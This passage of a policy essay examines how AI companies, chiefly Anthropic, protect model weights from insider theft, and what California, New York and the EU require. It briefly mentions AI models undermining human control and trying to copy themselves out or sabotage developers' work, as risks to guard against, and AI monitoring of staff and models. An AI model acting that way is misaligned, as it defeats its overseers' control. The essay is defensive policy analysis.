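| October 2024 | Several clearance levels; tools that don't expose the weights; temporary access with a stated reason and a colleague's approval; decoy weights | Non-binding plan, with many measures already in place |
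| May 2025 | Limits on outgoing data; approval by two people; control of software on staff computers | Description of practice |
| July 2026 | Central records of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by staff or models | Public goal |
| July 2026 | Security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research | Recommendation to the industry |
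| August 2026 | Fewer human and automated accounts that can reach the weights; outgoing traffic from computing clusters blocked by default | Announced change |

Anthropic's 2024 plan covered ideas as well as weights. The company said it would divide access to training techniques by role and regularly sweep its offices for listening devices. It introduced the May 2025 measures with its ASL-3 standard, and wrote at the time that the standard's first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

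That same month the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. It explained that it was worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards and some of them making chemical or biological weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than through theft, and that too few employees might be able to steal the weights to change the risk much.

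The first point is reasonable, but the second overlooks that even if few people could steal the weights, a single thief could distribute them widely. After somebody posted the LLaMA weights on 4chan, anyone who wanted a copy could get one. An insider may be unlikely to do the same with Claude's weights, but it would create the mass access that worried Anthropic.

### The rewrite of February 2026

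Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, including security. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company had to introduce stricter protection if a model passed a certain level of ability.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the revised policy dropped the commitment to pause if the required protection wasn't ready. SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry, but Anthropic didn't lower its existing protections. The change therefore affected future models more than the security of current ones.

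Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors in building a model that can automate AI research, or if all those competitors can show strong protections that it can't match.

This argument applies better to decisions about releasing models than to custody. If a thief steals Claude, other companies' security doesn't change what the thief has. Weak security elsewhere does reduce what Anthropic's security achieves, because a thief can steal an equally good model from the least secure developer. But that holds only while a rival's model is about as good, and a developer with the best model can't rely on that.

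Anthropic now publishes goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records one goal, launching ambitious research projects on security, as complete in April 2026. The company had chosen two projects and started work on them, but this research doesn't yet prevent theft. Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap from the public, partly to avoid informing attackers.

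METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Under the policy, such reviewers assess the report's information and arguments but don't have to try to copy the weights. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not how well they worked. The 2024 plan included simulated insider attacks by outside specialists, and a published result from one of those exercises would be much stronger evidence than either review.

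OpenAI and Google DeepMind also address internal risks in their safety frameworks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's requirement that safeguards withstand misaligned models and "malicious actors (either internal or external)", which clearly includes dishonest employees. The passage it quotes from Google DeepMind is about models that might undermine human control when the company uses them internally. Neither passage gives the number of people who may copy the weights, which an outsider would need to compare the companies with RAND's ceilings.

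### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report on these risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues.

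Neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could promise to give access to the weights only to employees who need it, decide that 2,000 do, and still comply. A more careful company that promised a limit of 20 would break the law by giving access to a twenty-first employee, so lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

Nathan Calvin, who has criticised Anthropic over a draft federal bill, says the separate framework the company wrote for legal compliance is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from its voluntary policy. So the policy people usually quote isn't necessarily the one a regulator could enforce.

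The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage the developer's work. They must also give the European AI Office a description of all the security measures they have implemented. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

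Under California's SB 53, a developer might never have to report that a spy had copied a model and used it quietly. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights (Anthropic, 2026). That seems the better rule, since the harm from a stolen model may come years after the theft.

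Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how many people have each level of access, how the company vets them and how often staff break security rules. They admit that this goes beyond current practice. They would put the information in a confidential annex, because publishing the defences against insiders could help a dishonest employee get around them. A regulator with such figures from several companies could at least compare how many people at each can copy the weights, which might be 20 at one company and 2,000 at another.
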